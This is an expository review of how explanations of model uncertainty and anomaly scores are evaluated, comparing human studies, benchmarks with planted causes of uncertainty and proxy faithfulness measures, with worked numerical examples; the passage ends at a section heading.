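# How to evaluate explanations of model uncertainty and anomalies: human studies, ground-truth benchmarks and proxy measures

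## What is being explained, and three meanings of "correct"

Explanations of model uncertainty and anomalies identify the parts of an input that caused a machine-learning model to give a warning. The warning may be a number showing how unsure the model is of a prediction. It may also be an alarm from a detector, a model that rates how abnormal an input is and raises the alarm when the rating passes a limit. Either way, the person who receives the warning learns that something is doubtful or odd, but not what. An explanation might list the features (individual input variables) that raised the uncertainty or abnormality rating. It is hard to establish whether such a list is correct, and researchers who test these explanations mean at least three different things by "correct".

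Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, describe a model that predicts house prices and relies heavily on size. When the model is given a house far larger than those in its training data, the size makes the predicted price uncertain, but it is still an important reason for the price itself. Explaining a prediction is therefore different from explaining its uncertainty, even when the same feature matters to both. For anomalies, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the example of software that monitors credit card payments and flags an abnormally expensive purchase. The bank clerk who handles the alert would want to know whether the amount, the country or the hour triggered it.

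### Two kinds of uncertainty and how to measure them

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the process that generates the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Nobody can do better than fifty-fifty at predicting whether a coin will land on "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but can find out from a dictionary. The paper also borrows an example from Kull and Flach, in which one weather forecaster has good grounds for putting the chance of rain at exactly 50%, while another offers 20% as a best guess from very little data.

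Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the setup. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the model has only one feature, so even a perfect model must guess in the overlap. This uncertainty is aleatoric for the one-feature model. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the uncertainty, but it also makes the learning problem harder, so the model needs more data. "The data are noisy" is therefore an explanation that holds only for a given choice of features.

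A method that explains uncertainty needs a number to explain. For a model that chooses among classes, this is usually the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each class and the sum runs over all classes. For example, a fact-checking model might judge a claim to be supported, refuted or neutral. With base-2 logarithms, probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.57, and an even split gives the maximum of 1.58.

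For a model that predicts a quantity, a common measure of uncertainty is ensemble variance. The developer trains several models, or runs one network several times with random parts switched off, and measures how far the predictions spread. Suppose five models price an ordinary house at 298, 299, 300, 301 and 302 thousand dollars. The variance is 2. If they price the very large house at 650, 700, 800, 900 and 950 thousand, the variance is 13,000. The standard deviation rises from about $1,400 to about $114,000.

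Entropy alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. A common formula splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts. The average entropy of the individual models' predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, which measures how much the models disagree, represents epistemic uncertainty. If two models both give "yes" a probability of 50%, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 100% and the other gives it 0%, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

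Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, doubt that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated this way. Using a case much like the one with two opposed models, they show that respectable definitions contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by the models' disagreement, but close to zero if it is defined, as other researchers do, by how many models still fit the data, since only two remain. They also cite Mucsányi and colleagues, who found that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rise and fall almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. In practice, an explanation of a model's "epistemic" uncertainty may therefore explain nearly the same number as an explanation of its aleatoric uncertainty, which makes any test of the explanation ambiguous too.

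### Anomaly scores

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. In their formal definition, an input x is an anomaly when p(x) ≤ τ, where p(x) is the probability density of x under normal conditions and τ is a small threshold. The true p is rarely known, so a detector learns an approximation from data that are mostly normal. It then gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher the more abnormal the input looks. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), for example, computes a score for the tests that Ford runs on transmissions at the end of the production line. For each phase of the test, the researchers divide the difference between a statistic and its threshold by the threshold, then take a weighted sum of the results across phases. The division keeps a phase with a large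 threshold from dominating the score.

A high anomaly score does not always indicate a threat. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, describe a computer user who copies and prints an unusual amount for a harmless reason. A security detector gives this user a high score, and an analyst has to work out that there is no threat. Explanations are meant to help the analyst do this faster.

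### Four forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the responsibility for a model's output. An uncertainty attribution does this for the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. One method, which Schiller and colleagues take from Bley and colleagues, computes a feature attribution for each ensemble member's prediction, then assigns more of the uncertainty to features whose attributions vary more across members. Engineers also use attributions to explain anomalies. In *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026), a component counts as responsible for an alarm when its contribution to the alarm statistic exceeds its own threshold.

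A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would be certain, or for which the detector would raise no alarm. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) introduced this form for uncertainty in *Getting a CLUE*. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), searches for a new input that minimises the sum of the model's uncertainty about it and its distance from the original. An unrestricted search can return unrealistic inputs, and the paper notes that it is of little use to tell people they would have got a loan if their age had been −10. CLUE therefore searches only among inputs that a generative model can produce, because that model has learned what realistic data look like. The explanation is the difference between the original and the new input. *PUPAE* (2024) applies a similar idea to anomalies in time series, where the field has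 no agreed format for explanations. Its explanation is the corruption that someone would have to remove to make the data look like a particular normal pattern.

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed an ordered list of features, starting with the one that matters most to the anomaly score. The analyst sees the features one at a time until they can recognise the anomaly. A list is better if the analyst needs fewer features to do this.

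An explanation can also be written text. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) built a system for language models that is also called CLUE but is a different method. This CLUE takes a claim with two or three pieces of evidence and computes the entropy of the model's verdict. It then finds passages that agree or conflict, and the model writes an account of how they affect its certainty. The account may correctly describe a conflict between two passages, and readers can easily miss that the model's doubt comes from a phrase somewhere else. Such an account has factual accuracy, because what it states about the input is true, but it lacks faithfulness, which is accuracy about what the model itself responds to.

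### Why there is no answer key

Testing a classifier is simple in principle, because its answers can be compared with the labels in a dataset. But those labels almost never give the reason for doubt. Siddiqui and colleagues observed that anomaly benchmarks come with neither correct explanations nor analysts to judge them. Ruff and colleagues add that most anomaly datasets have no labels at all, so it is unclear which points are anomalies, let alone why. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the lack of true uncertainty values as an open problem. For example, a photograph labelled "dog" comes with no record of how unsure a model should be about it.

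Annotators could try to fill the gap by marking the smudged part of a digit or the faulty part of a machine. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) objects that anyone who marks the "right" explanation for a neural network has to assume that the network learned nothing irrelevant. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, marking the boat gives the wrong explanation of the network's decision.

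The problem is worse for epistemic uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues point out that it depends only on the model, so nobody can compute it directly from the process that generated the data, even with full knowledge of that process. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, a learner has to separate positive points from negative ones by drawing a rectangle around the positive ones. If it may draw only upright rectangles, every rectangle that fits the training data also encloses a certain new point, so the learner is certain that the point is positive. If it may also tilt the rectangles, some that fit the data leave the point outside, so the learner is uncertain. The training data and the new point are the same in both cases, so no label in the dataset could give the cause of the uncertainty for both learners.

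An experimenter can still create epistemic uncertainty deliberately, for example by leaving all large houses out of the training data. The experimenter then knows what is missing, but has to assume that this gap caused the model's uncertainty.

### Three sensors and one alarm

Suppose a machine has sensors for vibration, temperature and pressure. A detector converts each reading into a standardised deviation, which is the number of standard deviations between the reading and its normal average. It then squares the three deviations and adds the squares.

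| Sensor | Standardised deviation | Squared | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| Temperature | 4 | 16 | 93% |
| Pressure | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1% |

The anomaly score is 17.25, which is above the alarm limit of 10, so the alarm goes off. Before the test, an engineer had planted a small vibration fault that moved the vibration reading by one standard deviation. The temperature was high because the day was hot.

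Suppose one explanation method gives the answer "temperature". This describes the detector correctly, because with temperature at its average the score would be 1.25 and there would be no alarm, whereas with vibration at its average the score would still be 16.25. But the answer misses the fault. Another method gives the answer "vibration", which identifies the fault but describes the detector incorrectly, since vibration supplied only 6% of the score. An operator may find either answer useful, "vibration" for repairing the machine and "temperature" for deciding whether the detector needs a correction for hot weather.

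"Correct" can therefore mean that an explanation is useful to people, which testers can check by measuring whether people do better with it. It can also mean that the explanation recovers a known cause, a source of uncertainty or abnormality that an experimenter planted or an annotator marked. Or it can mean that the explanation is faithful to the model. Testers usually check faithfulness with a proxy measure, a score computed from the model and the explanation alone, such as how far the anomaly score falls when they reset the top-ranked features.

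In real plants, engineers use contribution plots, which divide an alarm statistic among the sensors, and blame the sensors with the largest shares. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) called these plots by far the most popular way to find the cause of an alarm, and noted that there is no unique way to do the division. In the three-sensor detector, each square belongs to one sensor. Statistics that allow for correlations between sensors are harder to divide by sensor, and a faulty reading can raise the contributions of healthy sensors, which engineers call smearing.

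Alcala and Qin proved in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (2008) that a traditional contribution plot can point to the wrong sensor even when only one sensor has a fault, however large the fault is. In one of their cases, the score measures how far three readings depart from their usual relationship, and each sensor has a fixed weight in the calculation. If the squared weights are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11, and only the third sensor is off, the plot assigns 64% of the score to the first sensor and 11% to the third. It therefore misses the known cause. It also does badly on faithfulness, because the first reading was already normal, while resetting the third to normal would bring the score to zero.

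Alcala and Qin's alternative measures how much of the score can be removed by adjusting a single sensor's reading. They simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults. Among the faults that this kind of statistic detected, their method identified the right sensor in 90.9% of cases and the traditional plot in 78.3%. They could count successes only because they had planted the faults themselves.

### Who takes part in the test

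An older classification sorts tests by who takes part and what they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a test application-grounded if real users carry out a real task with the explanations, such as doctors making diagnoses. They recommend comparing the result with how much human-produced explanations help on the same task. A human-grounded test gives people, often without special training, a simplified task. In forward simulation, for example, people see explanations and then predict what the model will do on a new input; Antorán and colleagues' user study of CLUE was of this type. A functionally grounded test uses a formal measure instead of people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but also accept their use when a method is immature or experiments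 on people would be unethical.

This classification does not match the three meanings of "correct". Looking for a planted fault and checking faithfulness can both be done without human participants, so both count as functionally grounded, but they give opposite results for the answer "temperature". Schiller and colleagues use "correctness" only for faithfulness. They write that checking whether an attribution picks out a planted outlier "does not evaluate correctness", because the check relies on prior knowledge and leaves out the model's internals. They treat it instead as a test of "conveyance", which is how reliably uncertainty carries through to the attributions. A maintenance engineer, however, would more naturally call an explanation correct if it found the fault.

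## The case for testing explanations on people

An explanation is meant to help someone understand a model and act on that understanding. Researchers who test explanations on people conclude from this that only people can show whether an explanation works. A printout of every weight in a neural network would perfectly describe the source of its uncertainty, but nobody could use it. A correct ranking of 300 sensors might be little better for an operator who has two minutes to respond to an alarm.

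According to *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023), it is increasingly accepted that explanation methods should build on psychology and cognitive science and be evaluated with human participants. The paper also calls for a comparison group that gets no explanation, because earlier experiments found that explanations do not always help. Antorán and colleagues call human evaluation "a key step" in validating such tools, although they also tested their method, CLUE, on synthetic data without participants.

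### What participants do

In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output on a new input, and the experimenter runs the model to check whether they are right. The output itself need not be correct, because participants only have to predict it. A high score shows that the explanation gave people an accurate idea of how the model works, at least for inputs like those in the test.

Other experimenters give people a practical task, such as deciding whether to rely on a model's verdict, and measure whether explanations help them do it better. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this utility. Utility is closest to what users want, but it also depends on how good the model is and what else people can consult. An accurate explanation may make no difference if people could have reached the same decision without it.

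The cheapest study design asks people to rate or rank explanations for clarity, helpfulness or overall quality, or to report how much they trust the model. Sun calls an explanation plausible if it seems coherent and understandable, and distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness.

The same explanation can score well in one of these designs and badly in another. In the three-sensor example, someone given the answer "temperature" could predict another alarm on the next hot day, and so would do well at forward simulation, but would do badly at repairing the machine. Testing on people can therefore settle which answer is correct only after the experimenter has chosen a task.

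### CLUE's user study

For their forward-simulation test of CLUE, Antorán and colleagues set a threshold that classed roughly the 20% most uncertain test inputs as "uncertain". In each question, participants saw one uncertain and one certain example, both labelled, and predicted whether the model would be certain about a third.

The questions came from the LSAT dataset, which describes law students' academic performance with four features, and the COMPAS dataset, which describes criminal defendants with seven and is used to predict reoffending. In one COMPAS question, the uncertain example was a white man under 25 on a misdemeanour charge, with one prior conviction and a record of reoffending. The certain example was a Black man of the same age on the same charge, with no prior convictions and no reoffending. The new defendant was Hispanic and otherwise matched the certain example. To answer,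 participants had to judge whether the first man's criminal record or his race had made the model unsure.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing the certain example. CLUE generated the first. Local sensitivity, a simpler method, generated the second by moving the uncertain input one step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest. The third was a random certain input from the test data, and the fourth was a certain input that a person picked because it looked similar to the uncertain one.

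To avoid choosing questions that favoured CLUE, the researchers had a pilot participant select the new inputs and match each one with a similar uncertain example. Another person then chose the certain examples for the human version without seeing the new inputs. Ten machine-learning graduate students took each version of the survey, standing in for industry practitioners. The versions had the same 18 questions, nine per dataset, and differed only in the certain examples.

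| Source of the certain example | Correct, all questions | Correct when the model was certain | Correct when the model was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.22% | 71% | 96.25% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.22% | 38% | 92.5% |
| Random | 61.67% | 31% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 52.78% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

CLUE's lead comes almost entirely from the inputs about which the model was certain. Judging from the percentages, there were ten such questions and eight about uncertain inputs, so a participant who always answered "uncertain" would have scored 44%. The group shown random examples gave that answer about 149 times out of 180. The pilot participant had matched every new input with a similar uncertain example, which probably led people to guess "uncertain". CLUE's examples helped people see which changes would make the model certain. If the examples had only encouraged people to answer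 "certain" more often, accuracy on the uncertain inputs would have dropped well below 96%.

People shown local sensitivity explanations scored lower than people shown random examples. The gap was wider on COMPAS (48.89% against 61.11%) than on LSAT (56.67% against 62.22%). Antorán and colleagues conclude that local sensitivity misled people because it approximates a curved function with a straight line.

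The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The researchers report p-values of 0.000023 for CLUE against human-chosen examples, 0.000015 against random ones and 0.0000000026 against local sensitivity. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. But the 180 answers in each group came from only ten people, and one person's answers tend to be related, since someone who misunderstands the task will get many questions wrong. If answers from the same person had a correlation of just 0.1, the 180 answers would carry about as much information as 67 independent ones.

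Antorán and colleagues concede in a footnote that the answers may be dependent, which would violate the assumptions of their tests. Counting dependent answers as independent can make p-values too low, so they are wrong to argue that their p-values are low enough to give confidence anyway. A rank test comparing the total scores of ten people with those of ten others cannot produce a two-sided p-value below about 0.00001, even when everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. The p-value reported for local sensitivity is about 4,000 times smaller.

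The survey also included only 18 CLUE examples, so if a few were especially informative, all ten participants benefited. Participants averaged 14.8 correct answers with CLUE and 11.2 with human-chosen examples, which is still a large difference. It is good evidence that these CLUE examples helped these students, but much weaker evidence about how CLUE would perform on other inputs or with other users.

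A smaller study used images of handwritten digits. The researchers kept only fours, sevens and nines, then removed 520 sevens that had a dash across the stem or looked similar to those that did from the training data. They also removed fours with a closed, triangular top. The model became uncertain about both shapes. Five graduate students saw example digits labelled as certain or uncertain and correctly classified 67% of new digits. Five others also saw CLUE's changed versions of the uncertain digits and reached 88%. This comparison is closer to the question a developer would ask, because one group had no explanation, but it involved only ten people and ten questions.

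### Explaining why a model is confident

Le and colleagues ran a larger experiment with people who don't work in machine learning. They recruited 180 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half worked with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and half with one that predicts whether an employee will leave a company. For each model, the researchers randomly assigned 30 people to a control group, 30 to explanations in a table and 30 to explanations in a graph.

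Both models used logistic regression, which computes a probability from a weighted sum of the features. The researchers defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers, so probabilities of 80% and 20% give a confidence of 60%. Their counterfactual explanations show how changing a person's features would change the confidence but not the prediction. In one example, the model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. If the person were a manager, the prediction would be the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%. The table lists a few such alternatives, while the graph shows how confidence changes across all the values of one feature.

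Each participant saw ten sets of three people, for example three 25-year-olds who differed only in occupation, and was asked for which of them the model would be most confident. A correct answer gained one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero. Participants were paid $7, plus up to $2 depending on their score. They then rated the model on ten-point scales for eight aspects of trust, including whether it was predictable, reliable and safe.

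In both domains, people who saw explanations predicted the model's confidence better than the control group did. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports an effect size for each comparison, where 0 means neither group tends to score higher and 1 means everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. The effect sizes for income were 0.41 with the table and 0.62 with the graph, and those for employees were 0.85 and 0.87. The difference between tables and graphs was not statistically significant in either domain.

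The control group, however, saw only each person's details and the model's prediction, without confidence scores. Its members had to rely on common sense, and anyone who guessed would lose a point per question on average. The explanations contained both the scores and information about what changed them. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn from the two together, but not how much of the benefit comes from explaining confidence rather than displaying it. A control group shown confidence scores for a few unrelated people would have come closer to isolating the effect of the explanation.

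Participants could also answer some questions almost by looking them up. Someone who had seen the model's confidence for a service worker, a skilled specialist and a manager could rank three new people with those occupations in the same order. The researchers sorted participants' written explanations of their choices by type of reasoning. For categorical features, such as occupation, at least 89% of the comments on correct answers relied on the examples without mentioning any general relationship. For numerical features, such as pay, nearly all described the trend, which is better evidence that people had understood the model.

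The results on trust are less secure. The 2023 paper reports effect sizes above 0.41 for both understanding and trust, but the 2022 version reports effects on trust of 0.21 and 0.51 for income and 0.34 and 0.43 for employees. It also reports a p-value below 0.001 for the effect of 0.21. With 30 people in each group, the p-value would be about 0.16. The reported value would make sense if the test had counted each person's eight ratings separately, which is the same problem as in CLUE's study. More trust is also not always better, since people should trust a poor model less.

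The strongest argument for human testing in this experiment comes from the mistakes. Le and colleagues found that people misread explanations that described the model accurately:

- When the employee data showed job levels as numbers, many participants assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with the level, which it did not. This accounted for 39 of the 41 errors the researchers identified for categories in the table group, and 21 of 27 in the graph group.
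- One participant had to choose among daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247. The model was more confident that an employee would leave when pay was lower, but the participant chose 247 because it was closest to a rate of 400 in the explanation.
- Some people with graphs refused to extend a trend beyond the values on display, and said that they did not have enough information.

Comparing the explanations only with the model would have revealed nothing wrong. The researchers could turn these observations into practical advice, such as labelling categories with words and including every relevant value in a graph.

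### Explanations of doubt in fact-checking

The studies of CLUE and of confidence scores used small tables of features or simple images. The fact-checking CLUE instead uses sentences to explain a language model's uncertainty. Sun and colleagues asked 12 people to each rank explanations for ten claims by helpfulness, coverage, consistency, lack of redundancy and overall quality. For each claim, participants saw one explanation from ordinary prompting and two from different versions of the fact-checking CLUE, in random order and under neutral labels.

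Sun and colleagues report that participants ranked the fact-checking CLUE first 67–78% of the time and ordinary prompting first 24–34% of the time. But the CLUE figure combines two of the three explanations being ranked, and random ranking would put one of those two first about 67% of the time. CLUE's share was 67.8% for overall quality, almost exactly what chance would produce, and 73% for helpfulness. With 120 rankings per criterion, random variation alone would typically shift the share by about four percentage points.

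The average ranks, where 1 is best, are also close. For overall quality, the two versions of the fact-checking CLUE averaged 1.91 and 1.93, and ordinary prompting averaged 1.97. Participants seldom agreed with each other. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), 18 of the 20 values were below 0.16, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task. The rankings suggest at most a slight preference for CLUE, and they don't measure whether anyone checked claims better.

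In a follow-up experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured people's decisions as well as their opinions. It randomly assigned 208 people to three groups. The first received explanations of the model's uncertainty, written with the fact-checking CLUE and lightly edited by the researchers. The second received explanations of the model's verdict, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the model's certainty. All three groups saw the certainty as a percentage, so unlike Le and colleagues' experiment, this one separates the effect of explaining uncertainty from the effect of displaying it.

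Each participant assessed eight claims. The model was right about half of them, and participants could click to read the two documents behind each verdict. The researchers had planned to ask whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the model and its explanations, so the researchers instead gave participants five minutes to decide whether to use the model's prediction or do more research.

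| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was correct | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

People with either kind of explanation rated it as more helpful than the bare restatement, but the type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often they used the model's prediction (p = 0.164). This was true whether the prediction was right or wrong. The type of explanation also had no measurable effect on their trust in the system or confidence in their own decisions.

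Warren and colleagues do not report a separate test of accuracy, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If a good decision means using a correct prediction or doing more research on a wrong one, participants decided well about 70% of the time with explanations of uncertainty, 68% with explanations of the verdict and 69% with neither. This measure is somewhat strict, because more research can be sensible when a correct prediction has low certainty.

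Explaining uncertainty may still be useful. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, but could have missed a small one. Participants could also read the evidence themselves, and Warren and colleagues suggest that this made up for the differences between explanations. People with explanations opened fewer documents and decided about equally well, so the explanations may have saved them some reading. Judged by ratings alone, the explanations would have looked like a clear success, but they did not detectably improve decisions. Some participants also found the explanations of uncertainty "very contradictory", perhaps partly because these explanations list reasons for and against the same verdict.

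Showing people which parts of an answer are uncertain has not clearly improved accuracy either. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted. The fourth saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The diagram comes closest to an explanation because it shows which step in the reasoning is doubtful, but it does not give the reason for the doubt.

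People who saw highlighted words agreed with the model more often than people who saw no uncertainty information. The single score and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. The diagram, the most explanatory display, also led people to check less. They did fewer web searches and followed fewer of the links provided, even though half of the model's answers were wrong.

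## The case for known causes of uncertainty

The results of a human study depend on the task, the participants and the other information available to them. Some researchers avoid this dependence by creating the uncertainty themselves. If an experimenter adds noise to a dataset and lets a single feature control the amount, that feature is the correct explanation of the noise, regardless of people's opinions. The experimenter can then check an explanation method on thousands of inputs with little effort.

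### An exact answer for two features

Suppose an experimenter draws each value of Y from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean x1 and standard deviation e^x2. The feature x1 determines where Y tends to fall, and x2 determines how widely it scatters. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its standard deviation, and here it is

H = ½ log(2πe) + x2 ≈ 1.42 + x2,

measured in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Raising x1 moves the curve without widening it, so x1 does not appear in the formula.

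Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a total among the players who produced it. Here the features are the players. For each set of features, the experimenter holds those features at their actual values and averages the entropy over the possible values of the others. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in this number when the experimenter adds the feature to the set, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

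Suppose x1 and x2 are independent features with averages of 0 and 0.5, and an input has x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.5.

| Features held at their actual values | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.92 |
| x1 | 1.92 |
| x2 | 2.92 |
| x1 and x2 | 2.92 |

Adding x1 changes nothing in either order, so its Shapley value is exactly 0. Adding x2 raises the entropy by 1 in either order, so its Shapley value is 1, which is also the distance between x2 and its average. If a method gives x1 a share of 0.3, the experimenter knows it is too high by 0.3.

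Watson, O'Hara and colleagues used this form of attribution in all the experiments in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023). They point out that ordinary Shapley values, which explain a prediction, would do the reverse in a case like this, giving all the credit to the feature that sets the mean and none to the feature that sets the spread.

The exact answer depends on how uncertainty is defined. Watson and colleagues also define a version that measures how uncertain a person would be about Y if they knew only some of the features. Under that definition x1 does matter, because Y is harder to guess when its mean is unknown. If x1 is normally distributed with the same standard deviation as the noise, learning x1 lowers the entropy by about 0.35 nats for someone who already knows x2.

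Correlated features cause a similar problem. Suppose x1 and x2 both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Among inputs with x1 = 2, the average of x2 is now 1.5, so holding x1 at its actual value raises the average entropy to 2.92. Each feature then gets a Shapley value of 0.5, even though changing x1 would not change the noise. Filling in the missing features at random, without regard to the correlation, returns x1's value to 0 but may create combinations of values that never occur. Watson and colleagues leave the choice to the user, so a benchmark needs to state which convention its "true" attributions follow.

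### Generators with a formula

The simplest tests use a generator, a program that produces artificial data, whose entropy has a formula. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, built one for forecasts with several connected steps, such as electricity use over the coming hours. It has four input features and produces four steps:

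- x1 sets the mean of the forecast.
- x2 changes the variance, with a larger effect on later steps.
- x3 changes both the variance and the correlation between steps.
- x4 changes only the correlation.

The variance of step t is exp(0.5·t·x2 + 0.8·x3), so the entropy of that step is a constant plus 0.25·t·x2 + 0.4·x3. Every feature has an average of 0, and x2 and x3 both equal 1 in the input being explained. If a method explains each step separately, the correct attributions are therefore 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for x2 at steps 1 to 4, 0.4 for x3 at every step, and 0 for x1 and x4.

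That zero is misleading for x4, which affects the uncertainty of the forecast as a whole. If the steps are strongly correlated, the first step predicts the next one fairly well. In this example, two steps have a correlation of 0.92, which makes their joint entropy 0.94 nats lower than that of two independent steps with the same variances. Koenen and colleagues therefore also compute attributions for each step given the earlier ones, and for the whole forecast. Given the earlier steps, x4 makes the largest negative contribution, while x1 still gets zero.

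In this experiment, the model being explained is the generator itself. Nothing is learned from data, so the model responds to the cause of the uncertainty by construction. The zeros follow from the algebra, and any other result would have indicated a programming error. The experiment is still useful because it shows that the simpler method misses x4 by definition, so extra data would not help.

Watson and colleagues ran a harder test in which the method had to estimate the variance from samples. They generated data with four correlated features, each of which affected both the mean and the variance of the outcome. They fitted a model to predict the outcome and used its errors to estimate the variance. They then compared several ways of filling in missing features by measuring how far the resulting attributions were from the exact ones. Most became more accurate as the sample grew, but none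 was always best. Those that took correlations into account tended to do better when the correlations were strong.

### Controlled noise

In other experiments, researchers know which features affect the noise but not each feature's exact share. Watson and colleagues adapted a standard regression benchmark so that five of its ten features affected only the mean and the other five only the noise. They trained one model on 2,000 examples to predict the outcome, and another to predict the first model's squared errors. The second model's attributions should be near zero for the features that affect only the mean.

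Attributions for the features that do not control the noise were small but not exactly zero. The middle 90% of attributions covered a range 0.53 to 1.50 wide for each of the five features that control the noise, and 0.10 to 0.18 wide for each of the other five. The separation weakened when the researchers deleted values from the data at random. With half the values missing and 5,000 training examples, a feature that controlled the noise ranked above one that did not about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

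Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, used known noise to compare different explanation methods. Their own method adds a second output to a neural network, so that the network gives both a prediction m and an estimate s of the variance around it. Training minimises the sum of

log s + (y − m)² / s

over all examples, where y is the true value. A large s is costly when predictions are accurate, because it raises the first term. When predictions are often far off, a large s pays for itself by shrinking the second term. Existing feature attribution methods can then explain s in the same way as they would explain m.

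Iversen and colleagues score the explanations with two measures borrowed from research on explaining predictions. Rank accuracy is the proportion of the known causes that appear at the top of the explanation's ranking. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that goes to the known causes. Suppose two of five features control the noise, and a method gives them 50% and 10% of the attribution, while the others get 20%, 15% and 5%. Only one of the two causes is in the top two, so rank accuracy is 50%. Mass accuracy is 60%. The researchers also apply both measures to attributions averaged over a whole dataset. This is an easier test, because a method can identify the general causes of noise and still be wrong about individual inputs.

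They compared their method with CLUE and with Watson and colleagues' InfoSHAP on artificial data and on MNIST+U, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with known causes of uncertainty. They report that their simpler method found the causes more reliably on artificial data and did better in most settings across their whole benchmark.

The comparison may be unfair to CLUE, which produces a changed input, not attributions. Iversen and colleagues treated the size of the change in each feature as its attribution. But CLUE looks for one small change that removes the uncertainty, and there may be several. For one woman in the COMPAS data, Antorán and colleagues found that the model became certain if they changed either her prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge, or her sex and age group. If an experimenter had planted all four features as causes, each of these changes would have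 missed two of them, even though it correctly showed how to remove the uncertainty.

### Features outside the training range

Noise creates aleatoric uncertainty. To create epistemic uncertainty, experimenters can move a feature away from its values in the training data, so that the model has little relevant training data. The moved feature should then rank high in an explanation of the uncertainty. *Using Explainable AI to Measure Feature Contribution to Uncertainty* (Brown and Talbert, 2022) showed that standard attribution methods can produce such explanations for epistemic uncertainty in deep neural networks.

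Watson and colleagues tried a mild version of this test on four real datasets, including one on breast cancer and one on diabetes. For each, they trained a model based on decision trees, then added a little random noise to one feature of the test data. The altered feature received large attributions, some positive and some negative. Because the inputs were otherwise real, this test is closer to practice than one on generated data. But the altered values rarely fell outside the training range, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. A larger shift might not have helped with this type of model, because a decision tree treats all values beyond its last split alike.

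Shifting a feature's values also does not guarantee that the feature causes much uncertainty. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) describes an experiment in which three features all shifted by 10 units. Their Shapley values for the model's uncertainty were 0.0291, 0.0042 and 0.0004, so one feature received about 86% of the total. A statistical test on the inputs would have flagged all three equally. If an experimenter had counted all three as equally important causes, the attributions would have looked wrong even if they described the uncertainty estimate accurately. The same problem affects relative rank improvement, a score that Schiller and colleagues use for tests with controlled changes to the input.

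### CLUE's synthetic evaluation

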